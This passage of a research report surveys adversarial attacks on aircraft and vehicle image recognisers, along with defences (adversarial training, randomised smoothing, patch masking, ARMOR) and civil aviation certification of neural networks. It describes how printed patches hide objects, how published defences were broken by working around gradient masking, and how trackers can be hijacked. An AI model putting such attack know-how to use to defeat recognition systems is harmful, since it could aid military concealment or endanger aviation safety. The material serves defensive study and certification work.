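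At present, the evidence better supports doubts that printed patches work against real aircraft. The successful trial means they can't be ruled out, but it used three cars filmed from 40 to 60 metres, which is very different from a bomber in a satellite image.

### The missing aircraft tests

None of the scores above come from a printed patch on a full-size aircraft, and it is hard to guess how well one would work. A parked bomber has room for a sheet ten metres wide and may stay in the same spot for days, so a crew could place the pattern carefully. But the fuselage is curved, the sheet would flap or crease, and a satellite would view it through the whole atmosphere. Armed forces may well have tested this without publishing the results.

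Evidence is also lacking on current detectors. The simulations suggest that patches on the aircraft work less well against newer designs, but an attacker would also have newer methods. Woo and Lee mention a 2024 paper on keeping printed patches closer to their digital originals and a 2025 paper on background patches that take up less space.

The studies also measured whether the detector found the aircraft or vehicle, not whether it identified the type correctly. Adhikari and colleagues describe earlier work in which patches made a classifier label a naval vessel as civilian, so a patch could conceivably make a classifier label a bomber as an airliner.

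A good test would film the same parked aircraft uncovered, under a net, with a random pattern and with a computed patch, from several heights on the same day. It would then run several current detectors on the footage, including some that the patch makers had never seen, and count the missed aircraft at a fixed rate of false alarms. Such a test would be expensive. Du and colleagues had to leave out some combinations of light and movement in their trial with three cars, partly because of the cost of civil aviation approval and staff.

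## Which defences make recognition harder to fool?

The best-tested defence against small pixel changes is adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. The strongest network trained this way classifies 62% of everyday photographs correctly under a standard attack, but it is less accurate than undefended networks on ordinary pictures. Against printed patches, training with random patches and blacked-out backgrounds has given the most promising results, though neither these results nor the 62% figure come from tests of aircraft recognition.

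### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds an attack to every training step. The software first alters each image to raise the error as much as it can within a limit, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the image, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's changes and L for the loss. Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with a few steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Each PGD step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with three PGD steps takes roughly four times as long.

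*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives typical results for a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. With ordinary training, the network's accuracy was 92.0% on unaltered images and 4.9% under an attack limited to changes of eight brightness levels. With adversarial training, accuracy fell to 77.6% on unaltered images but rose to 52.9% under attack.

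Training a network on attacked images may make it less accurate on ordinary ones because it learns to ignore useful details that an attacker can alter. Suppose that wing shape alone identifies 90% of aircraft correctly, and that thousands of faint textures raise this to 99%. An attacker can reverse the textures by changing each pixel slightly, but can't reshape a wing that way. Once the network learns to ignore the textures, its accuracy on ordinary images drops back to 90%. Researchers disagree about whether better training could avoid this loss.

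### The best current scores

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard combination of attacks. In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 of its adversarially trained models with undefended networks. These are the most robust models on three of its tests, with accuracy in per cent:

| Test images | Attack limit | Under attack | Ordinary images | Best undefended network, ordinary images |
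|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 62.1 | 78.8 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 44.8 | 75.1 | 96.1 |

Defences have improved, but slowly. An older copy of the RobustBench leaderboard lists 44.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a well-known method from 2018, and 65.9% for the leader in late 2020. The newest model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024.

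The last column overstates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best undefended networks also have different designs. Compared with undefended networks of the same design, the adversarially trained ImageNet models lost 8.5 percentage points on average. The true loss may be a little higher, since Bunzel took some of the undefended scores from older training recipes. On CIFAR-100, the average loss was 14.0 points where an exact match was available, compared with 7.9 on CIFAR-10. If the loss grows with the number of classes, it could be large for a classifier that has to separate 100 aircraft variants, but RobustBench has no aircraft test.

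The 62.1% figure also applies only to changes of up to 4 brightness levels, whereas the published attacks on aircraft classifiers allowed changes of up to 10 or 16 levels.

The evidence on adversarial training is less favourable for detectors. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) cite a detector whose ordinary mean average precision (mAP) fell by 36% after adversarial training. Their own adversarial training, on a few hundred overhead images, was unstable and gave poor results in every test.

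### Do robust networks see what people see?

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether networks that ignore invisible changes to an image also judge images more like people do. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. For each pair, a search program adjusted the input to an image generator until the two classifiers gave confident but different answers, such as "military plane" and "race car". This produced 1,008 disputed images covering eight classes. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, ten to each image.

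The classifiers matched individual human choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. The majority choice of the other participants predicted those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images that all ten people labelled the same way, the classifiers agreed with them no more often than chance.

The average score across the four classifiers had to be 50%, because the two classifiers in a pair always disagreed and each human choice matched exactly one of them. These figures are therefore less damning than they look, but they do show that none of the four stood out. A classifier with human-like judgement would have scored about 86% and pushed the others below 50%.

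The results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative because these classifiers were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people more often.

Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's outputs only for images very close to ordinary ones. An image of a bomber covered in tyres differs from one of the same bomber uncovered by far more than a few brightness levels, so a good score on the RobustBench benchmark gives little reason to expect a sensible output.

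### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

A good score under AutoAttack shows only that certain attacks failed. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit alters the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The best-known way to get one for a large classifier is randomised smoothing:

1. Make a small batch of copies of the image, add different random noise to each, and let the classifier's most common answer decide the label. Suppose it is "Tu-95".
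2. Make 1,000 more noisy copies and count how many get the same label. Suppose that 925 do.
3. Calculate a cautious lower limit for the share of all possible noisy copies that would get this label. For 925 out of 1,000, it is about 90%, with 99% confidence.
4. Convert this share into a radius within which the label can't change.

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the formula for the radius in 2019:

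R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the lower limit on the winning label's share and p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's share. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. For those two shares and σ = 0.25, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32.

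The method works because two nearly identical images produce nearly identical collections of noisy copies, so the vote can't shift much between them. Stronger noise gives a larger radius if the vote stays equally clear, but it also hides the small details that distinguish aircraft variants.

The radius limits the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squares of the changes to each value. If an attacker changes all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour crop equally, a radius of 0.32 limits each change to 0.32 / √150,528, or about a fifth of one brightness level. The two-level shift that caused a Tu-95 to be recognised as an An-12 in the earlier example is more than nine times this limit.

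Other threats are even further outside the limit:

- **A patch** of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each of its 1,200 values by 0.5 has a size of 17, about 54 times the radius.
- **Light fog** that changes every value by 0.06 has a size of 23, about 73 times the radius.
- **A new viewpoint** moves every edge in the picture, so large numbers of pixels change completely.

The classifier may still give the right answer in these cases, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it. A certificate also doesn't mean that the label is correct. If the classifier labels an unlisted bomber as a Tu-95 in nearly every noisy copy, randomised smoothing will certify that wrong label.

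The method is also slow. Wang and colleagues call it impractical for detection because each video frame needs thousands of runs. WS-YOLO, the small satellite detector described earlier, processes about 181 images per second, so 1,000 noisy copies of one image would take it 5.5 seconds.

Some certified defences cover patches. ObjectSeeker, for example, runs a detector on versions of the image with different parts masked, so at least one version should be free of the patch. But according to Wang and colleagues, it fails against several patches or a large one.

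### Finding and masking patches

Another approach is to find the patch and cover it before the detector runs. Computed patterns often contain more varied detail than their surroundings, which the software can measure with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in a small window that have brightness level i. A window of plain concrete, split equally between two greys, has an entropy of 1 bit. A window in which all 256 levels are equally common has 8 bits. A defence called Jedi looks for windows with unusually high entropy, while a newer one, PAD, compares how closely neighbouring areas are related and how well they compress.

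Attackers can respond by making the pattern smoother, which also helps it survive printing and blur. In an example from Wang and colleagues with two patched cars, PAD masked only one patch, and the detector still missed that car, perhaps because the mask covered much of its roof.

In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that backs technology for US intelligence agencies, tested whether patches designed to hide objects are easy to detect. For *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten pasted ten patches from two academic papers at random sizes and positions onto 1,667 satellite image tiles from RarePlanes. A detector trained on these tiles found the patches in 1,029 test images with an F1 score of 0.999. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) suggests running such a patch detector alongside the normal one, so that a patch meant to hide an object could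 reveal its presence.

The test was easy, though, because the detector was trained and tested on the same ten patterns. The patches were also digital rather than printed. An attacker could compute a new pattern that fools both detectors, and Van Etten left "stealthy" patches for later work. The result shows that known patches are easy to find, which is useful if attackers reuse published designs.

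### Training with random patches: ARMOR

ARMOR, published in August 2026, changes the training instead of searching for patches. Wang and colleagues designed it for users who have only a few hundred labelled images from the place where they will use the detector. It has three training phases:

1. Fine-tune the detector on the ordinary images.
2. Black out everything outside the labelled boxes, put a patch of random pixels on each object, and continue training.
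3. Mix the original images back in, also with random patches on the objects, so that the detector doesn't learn to report anything that isn't black.

Blacking out the background should stop the detector from relying on the surroundings, a problem that Shaya found to be serious in radar images. The random patches train it to recognise a car even with a strange pattern on its roof. Neither step needs extra labels or a computed attack.

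The main test used 843 images of the side street from Du and colleagues' patch trial, 780 for training and 63 for testing. The detector was YOLOv3. These are its average confidence scores for the cars, where 0.5 is the usual threshold for reporting one:

| Defence | No patch | Patch made for the original detector | Patch made for the fine-tuned or defended detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.14 | – |
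| Fine-tuning only | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.30 or less |
| PAD | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.30 or less |
| SHIELD (image compression) | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.30 or less |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

For smoothing, PAD and SHIELD, the last column uses a patch computed against the fine-tuned detector without the added defence. A patch designed to beat those defences might have lowered their scores further, so the choice of patch doesn't explain ARMOR's lead.

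Most of the gain came from the training phase with blacked-out backgrounds. Adding random patches to ordinary fine-tuning raised the score under the strongest patch in the table from 0.14 to 0.25, and adding the blacked-out phase raised it to 0.59. However, that phase alone caused many false alarms, and average precision (AP) on unpatched images fell to 64%. The final phase restored AP to 100%.

ARMOR also worked with printed patches. On real cars in the side street, its average score was 0.75, compared with 0.38 for the fine-tuned detector and 0.01 for the undefended one. In a test with palm-sized toy cars and motion blur, ARMOR scored 0.59 with the patch, compared with 0.23 for the fine-tuned detector. But without the patch, ARMOR scored only 0.65 and the fine-tuned detector 0.95, so the defence lowered the score on unpatched cars when they looked different from those in training.

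There are two reasons to be cautious about the main result. First, when Wang and colleagues varied their attack, the most successful version lowered ARMOR's average score to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. Second, the choice of measure makes ARMOR's advantage look larger. Under the strongest patch in the table, AP was 97% for ARMOR and 95% for the fine-tuned detector. The patch lowered the fine-tuned detector's scores, but the cars still ranked above nearly everything else, so a lower threshold might have recovered many of them with few false alarms, if the operator had known to use one.

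Nothing in ARMOR is specific to cars, and MAR20 already has the bounding boxes needed to try it on aircraft. But a box around an aircraft contains a lot of concrete between the wings and the tail, so blacking out everything outside the box would leave more background than it does for a car. Blacking out everything outside each aircraft's outline might work better.

### Using a second sensor or several frames

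A printed colour pattern is invisible to radar and mostly disappears in infrared, so adding a radar or infrared sensor should make a camera-based recogniser harder to fool. Chen and Chu (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, describe how attacks differ between sensors. Attackers try to fool a camera by changing how the target looks, an infrared sensor by changing the target's heat pattern (for example, with special light bulbs), and radar by changing how the target reflects the signal.

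Adding a second sensor can make an aircraft harder or easier to hide, depending on how the software combines the results. Suppose an attack hides an aircraft from a camera 60% of the time and from an infrared sensor 20% of the time, and the failures are independent. If the recogniser reports anything that either sensor finds, it misses only 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of the aircraft, but it also passes on the false alarms of both sensors. If it reports only what both sensors find, it raises fewer false alarms but misses 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 68% of the aircraft, which is more than with the camera alone.

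The failures may not be independent either. Xingxing Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that a single patch could hide people from both a visible-light and an infrared detector in about 70% of cases. The patch relied on its shape, which both sensors could detect, rather than its colours. In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues designed objects, such as an oddly shaped traffic cone, that self-driving software missed while using both a camera and a laser scanner. Both teams had to design for two sensors at once, which is more work than printing a pattern for one. I know of no comparable public test on aircraft.

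Checking several video frames helps against brief errors. If an attack hides an aircraft in 70% of frames, independently in each frame, the chance that it stays hidden in all five of five frames is 0.7⁵, or 17%. But a patch on the wing is present in every frame, so the failures tend to occur together. A rule that requires detections in three out of five frames can also discard a real aircraft that the detector picks up only occasionally.

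Attackers can also target tracking software, which links the boxes drawn around objects in successive frames by predicting where each object will move next. Yunhan Jia and colleagues showed in 2020 that an attacker can shift a box slightly so that the software predicts the wrong path and loses the object. In their digital tests on driving videos, this attack succeeded nearly every time after altering three frames on average, while attacks aimed only at the detector succeeded in at most 25% of cases. Multiple frames help mainly when the viewing angle changes between them, since a patch that works from one angle may fail from another.

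### Why many published defences failed

Many defences looked strong only because the attack used to test them missed images that would have fooled the classifier. For example, some defences compress each image before classification. Compression rounds numbers, and a tiny change to a number usually doesn't alter its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. This stops PGD, just as the rounding error in softmax can. An attacker who knows about the compression can calculate the gradient as if there were no rounding, then test the resulting image with the rounding in place.

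In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hiding the gradient, and the researchers used this trick and similar ones to break six of those completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke all 13 defences they studied, even though the developers had tried to test them against informed attackers.

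Published defences can fail almost completely. On the late-2020 RobustBench leaderboard, four scored between 0% and 1.35% under AutoAttack, while an undefended network scored 0%.

Some studies still use weak tests. In the 2025 study with the small CIFAR-10 network, Sun and colleagues also proposed a defence that compares an image's features at several layers with the average features of each class. If the features don't follow the usual path of any class, the software treats the image as attacked and relies on the middle layers to classify it. They report 44.2% accuracy under attack without the heavy computation of adversarial training.

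However, the attack targeted only the original network, not the added check. An attacker who knew about the check could also push the middle-layer features towards the wrong class. The 44.2% is therefore not comparable with the 52.9% for adversarial training, and the figure could be far lower against such an attacker.

### A sound test, and what GARD left behind

A sound test is adaptive, meaning that the testers design the attack around the defence. For an aircraft recogniser, they should:

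- give the attacker the network's weights and a full description of the defence, including any masking or compression;
- try several attacks, including some that don't use the gradient, because a gradient-based attack that does worse than blind search is probably faulty;
- increase the attack limit until accuracy falls to zero, since an attack that fails even with unlimited changes isn't working;
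- include a random pattern of the same size as any patch;
- compare the defended recogniser with an undefended one trained on the same images, at the same false alarm rate.

Adaptive tests take skill, and RobustBench calls them too time-consuming to standardise. It therefore runs the same attacks on every model and accepts only certain kinds of defence. This makes its scores comparable, but a developer whose defence it doesn't accept still needs an adaptive test.

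The US military's research agency, DARPA, set up the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme to improve both defences and tests. In its announcement, DARPA (2019) gave the example of a self-driving car's software that mistook a stop sign with altered markings for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Existing defences worked only against particular attacks, so GARD aimed to find defences against broad classes of attack.

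GARD mainly produced public tools for testing. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists a testbed, a toolbox, a dataset and training materials from researchers at companies including IBM and Google, the non-profit MITRE and the University of Chicago. The testbed, Armory, tests defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios that users can change (DARPA, 2021). It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began outside GARD and also covers attacks that tamper with training data or copy a model. The dataset, Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText, contains real-world examples of physical patch attacks (ExecutiveGov, 2021).

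In March 2024, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported that DARPA had handed GARD's defensive technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. There seem to be no public results from testing the technology on a military aircraft recogniser.

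## What must an image-recognition system prove before it is certified for civil aviation?

A manufacturer that wants to put a runway detector in an aircraft must show that the detector's errors are rare enough given the harm they could cause. For ordinary software, much of the evidence comes from tracing each line of code to a written requirement, but a trained network has no such lines. Aviation authorities are working on a substitute that relies on the training data, the training process and statistical tests. The European version is still a proposal, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) doesn't yet accept trained networks in the functions whose failure would be most dangerous.

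### Why line-by-line checks don't fit a network

DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept for airborne software, relies on tracing code to requirements and testing it against them. Suppose a requirement for a warning system reads "sound an alarm below 500 feet if the wheels are up". A programmer writes a few lines of code for it, and an inspector can trace those lines back to the requirement. Code that traces to no requirement shouldn't be there. A tester can try every case: above and below 500 feet, with the wheels up and down.

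A runway detector has requirements, such as "find the runway from three kilometres away", but no programmer writes down what a runway looks like. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the intended behaviour comes from the training images, and nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement. Code coverage, the usual check for untested code, also stops working. If a tester tries a conventional landing-gear warning system only with the wheels up, a coverage tool shows that part of the code never ran. In a neural network, every image passes through all the neurons to some degree, so one test image can produce 100% coverage.

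The network on the aircraft can also differ from the one the developers trained. They train it on powerful computers and then convert it for a small onboard processor, often by rounding the weights. The conversion can shift the network's scores slightly, which can change the answer for a borderline image, so the developers have to test the converted version too.

A network with fixed weights gives the same answer each time it processes the same image, but correct answers on one set of images don't prove that it will be right on the next set.

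### How rare must a failure be?

Authorities sort failures by their worst likely effect. These are the usual targets for large aeroplanes, with the amount of failure-free testing that would be needed to demonstrate each one:

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Assurance level | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 3,000 |
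| Major: significantly smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | C | 300,000 |
| Hazardous: serious injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 30 million |
| Catastrophic: probable loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 3 billion |

The targets are looser for small aircraft. For a light aeroplane with one piston engine, US guidance allows a catastrophic failure rate of one in a million.

The last column follows from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%:

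(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, a system must complete 2,995 trials without a failure. If it fails once, it needs about 4,740 trials. For a rate of one in a billion flight hours, a thousand aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 342 years without a failure.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software, because it would take far too long. Authorities therefore assign conventional software an assurance level and demand more rigorous development at the higher levels, rather than asking for a measured failure rate.

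Developers can't produce all the evidence that this rigour normally yields for a network, so they have to rely more on statistical tests, which would take too long at levels A and B. This helps to explain why EASA, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, will at first accept trained networks only at level C or below.

### EASA's learning assurance

EASA set out its expectations in a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, and published Issue 02 in March 2024. EASA describes the paper as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance, but can already apply it to individual projects.

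The paper classifies systems by how much they do on their own. Level 1 systems assist a person, and level 2 systems share tasks with one. Level 3 covers advanced automation, which Issue 02 leaves for later. A detector that outlines the runway on a pilot's display would probably be level 1, and one that steers the aircraft under the pilot's supervision would be level 2. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to D, which depend on how much harm a failure could cause.

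The central idea is learning assurance, which is evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the network performs well enough on new images. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and tests on the way up. EASA adds a second V for collecting data, training the network and checking it, making a W.

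Before training the network, the developer states its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it is meant to work. For a runway detector, the ODD might cover paved runways with painted markings, distances of 300 metres to three kilometres, approach angles of 2.5 to 3.5 degrees, daylight, and visibility of at least five kilometres. The ODD determines which images the developer needs, and test results apply only within it.

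A good operational design domain (ODD) is hard to write. Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that developers get little guidance on defining one. Listing a separate range for each condition can also hide dangerous combinations, such as low sun on a wet runway. Eight conditions with five settings each produce 390,625 combinations, so even a very large image collection will have no images for most of them.

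**Generalisation.** Developers must provide a numerical limit on how much worse the network could perform on new images than in the test. For n independent test images, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the limit

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

with confidence 1 − δ. With 3,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.2 percentage points. This formula works for any test result, whereas the zero-failure calculation uses the fact that no errors occurred and gives a much tighter limit of 0.1%. Limits calculated from the training images and the size of the network are usually far looser, and for deep networks they can exceed 100%, which makes them useless.

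NASA researcher Brat records in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* that an early draft asked for "quantifiable generalisation guarantees". The later wording, "bounds", is more realistic because bounds hold only with a stated confidence and only for images of the same kind as the test images.

**Stability.** A small change to the image should not cause a large change in the answer. In symbols,

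if ‖x′ − x‖ < δ, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

where x is the image, x′ the altered image and f(x) the network's output. Here δ is the size of a change to the image. A developer might require that slightly brighter sunlight never moves a reported runway corner by more than two pixels. Training should be stable too, so that replacing a few training images doesn't produce a very different network.

The detector should also work in adverse conditions, such as a dirty lens, glare or a partly hidden runway. If it can't, a monitor should detect the problem and withhold the output. Randomised smoothing certifies robustness only to small pixel changes, so developers still need to test with real dirt and glare.

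EASA also expects explanations that suit each user. An engineer may need a heat map showing which parts of an image influenced the system's answer, while a pilot needs to know when to ignore the display. Recorded data should allow investigators to reconstruct what the system did before an accident.

EASA lets developers choose their accuracy measures and targets, but they must justify them in the safety assessment. MLEAP, a research project that EASA oversaw, examined practical methods for testing generalisation, robustness and the completeness of data.

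### The European proposal

On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which would turn much of this guidance into detailed specifications. EASA presents the specifications as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

EASA described the main requirements to a trade magazine. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations would have to:

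- define the operational domain and show that the training, validation and test images represent it;
- keep these sets of images independent of one another and check their quality and labels;
- verify performance and robustness, then monitor the system in service;
- retrain only on the ground and introduce each new version through a documented process, because the system may not learn in flight.

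The proposal would also limit how critical the first AI systems may be.

In its public descriptions of the proposal, EASA gives no minimum accuracy but says that organisations must define measurable performance indicators. A single minimum would make little sense because the rules cover everything from maintenance to air traffic control. A detector that is right 99% of the time might be useful as a reminder to a pilot in clear weather, but it would be unacceptable for landing an airliner in fog.

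The requirements for adversarial inputs are less clear. Article 15 of the AI Act includes adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk systems should resist, where appropriate. EASA's summaries of the aviation specifications refer more generally to robustness and to inputs from outside the intended domain. The Act sets no attack limit, so a developer can't tell from it whether to test changes of two brightness levels or 16, or a printed patch beside the runway.

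The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose decision-making nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Taken literally, that standard would exclude most deep networks, because a heat map shows only roughly which pixels influenced the result.

According to EASA's *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025), the agency told national authorities in November 2025 that it had dropped its plan for a new set of rules called "Part AI" in favour of detailed specifications, which it calls a "soft law" approach. Cyprus worried that the rules might be outdated by 2027. EASA replied that it was trying to speed up the work and was issuing special conditions for individual projects in the meantime.

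The first proposal is still a proposal. In a paper for a conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed it among recent work but did not mention an adopted version. A second proposal is meant to connect the general specifications to the existing rules for each area of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that EASA planned it for 2026, but the September paper does not mention it. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* list 17 sets of regulations still to be connected, from aircraft design to aerodromes.

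The guidance has developed faster than the rules. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper, which extends coverage to level 3 systems and to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed on 12 August.

Approvals may come first for modest functions. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* named runway-overrun warnings and then traffic detection as likely candidates. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 paper reports none. Systems that act for the pilot may take much longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any level 2 system before 2035.

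### The joint standard and the American approach

Manufacturers sell the same aircraft in Europe and the United States, so they want one standard that both authorities accept. EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States are writing one for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It would serve a similar role to DO-178C.

The joint committee began work in 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. The committee was then still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A companion report on use cases, once due in the second quarter of 2026, is now due in June 2027.

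The first edition of the new standard will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, and only up to assurance level C. It leaves out information security, which EUROCAE plans to address in a separate report that is still a draft. A developer could therefore follow the standard and still have no agreed way to test a runway detector against adversarial examples.

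The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual applications. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* recommends using existing procedures wherever they work, beginning with low-risk functions, and approving fixed networks before any that keep learning. It doesn't contain detailed certification rules.

One of the first test cases was a small network from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. It is a level D function because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network's operating conditions, training data, training process and test results, and the FAA approved a way of showing compliance. However, the case is a limited precedent for cameras. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which its developers could presumably use to calculate the right answer for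 any number of inputs, whereas no algorithm can do this for an arbitrary photograph of a runway.

At technical meetings with industry, the FAA has also named six properties for which it expects requirements and evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them as precision, behaviour inside and outside the ODD, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to input changes, and completeness of the data. "Precision" here means how closely the output matches the expected output, rather than the share of reports that are correct.

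The FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasizes the development process too much and the finished network too little. The concern is reasonable because a team can document every step and still produce a detector that fails on snowy images. But measurements of the finished network can't demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, so for the most critical functions the FAA will also need evidence from the process or the design.

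### Runway detection as a worked case

Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing and the detection of runway incursions, traffic and wildlife among the uses of computer vision in aviation. EASA's concept paper examines visual landing guidance with the Swiss company Daedalean and automatic taxiing with Boeing.

A landing system can estimate its distance from the runway's apparent width:

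d = f × W / w

where W is the real width in metres, w is the width in pixels and f describes the camera. With f = 2,292 pixels, which is about 40 pixels per degree, a runway 45 metres wide appears 34.4 pixels wide from three kilometres away. If the detector makes it one pixel too wide, the system places the aircraft about 85 metres too close. At 300 metres, the same error amounts to less than one metre.

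The usual overlap test, which requires an intersection over union of at least 0.5, would accept bounding boxes that are far too inaccurate for landing. A requirement for the detector should therefore limit the position error in metres at each distance.

The best-known public dataset for this task is LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), which Mélanie Ducoffe and colleagues released in 2023. It contains about 17,000 synthetic images and 1,800 labelled frames from real landing videos. To make the synthetic images, a program places a virtual camera on the approach path in Google Earth and calculates the positions of the runway's corners. The camera positions fall within stated limits of distance and angle, which gives the dataset a clear geometric ODD.

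Weather is less well covered, because Google Earth pictures are mostly clear and cloud-free. These flat images also don't fully reproduce approach lights, wet asphalt or a dirty windscreen, so the real frames are more valuable for testing. But there are only 1,800 of them, fewer than the 2,995 independent trials needed to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 1,000, and frames from the same video are not independent.

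In Airbus's Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project, which ended in 2020, an A350 airliner taxied, took off and landed automatically with the help of image recognition. Airbus reported more than 500 test flights, about 450 of which collected video for developing the software. It tested the automatic functions on six flights, each with five take-offs and landings.

Even if all 30 landings went perfectly, the zero-failure calculation shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. The flights were strong evidence that vision-based landing is possible, but they could not show that it is safe enough for passengers. Thirty landings would not show that for a conventional landing system either, but its developers could add evidence from its code and from decades of experience with similar equipment.

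### Monitors and second sensors

A network doesn't have to meet a target alone if another part of the system catches its mistakes. For a runway detector, a conventional program can check whether the four reported corners fit a runway of the known length and width. It can also compare the calculated position with satellite navigation, and check that the aircraft hasn't apparently jumped 50 metres sideways between two frames. Engineers can trace these simple checks to requirements in the usual way.

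Suppose the network gives a dangerously wrong position on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses one in 100 of these errors. An error then goes undetected on one approach in 100,000. Demonstrating this rate directly would take about 300,000 failure-free approaches. Testing the two parts separately seems much easier. The network would need about 3,000 approaches, and the monitor would have to catch 299 errors out of 299.

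But the network would make 299 errors only over about 299,000 approaches. Developers would have to create most of the errors themselves, for example by moving the corners the network reports, and the result would be reliable only if these artificial errors resembled the network's real ones. A monitor that catches every artificial jump might still accept a taxiway about as wide as the runway.

Monitors also raise false alarms. If a monitor wrongly rejects 1% of good approaches, pilots who rely on the system have to abandon those landings or switch to another method.

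A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons than the camera. Glare that hides the runway from the detector will also affect a monitor that uses the same picture, but it would not affect satellite navigation. However, some manufacturers want visual landing because satellite signals can fail or be jammed, and the comparison would then be unavailable when it mattered most. An infrared camera or a radar would avoid that problem at extra cost.

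In a 2023 case study of a system that reads airport signs, Konstantin Dmitriev and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich argued that a redundant pair of different networks could meet level C. An earlier version with one network had met level D. Their argument follows an established method for combining independent components, but the transfer attacks on aircraft classifiers suggest that separately trained networks may not fail independently.

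EASA also might not accept a lower assurance level for each part. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA does not relax its requirements for a network simply because the network belongs to a larger system. Monitors can reduce the accuracy a network needs without necessarily reducing the evidence its developers must supply.

### Can test images stand in for real flights?

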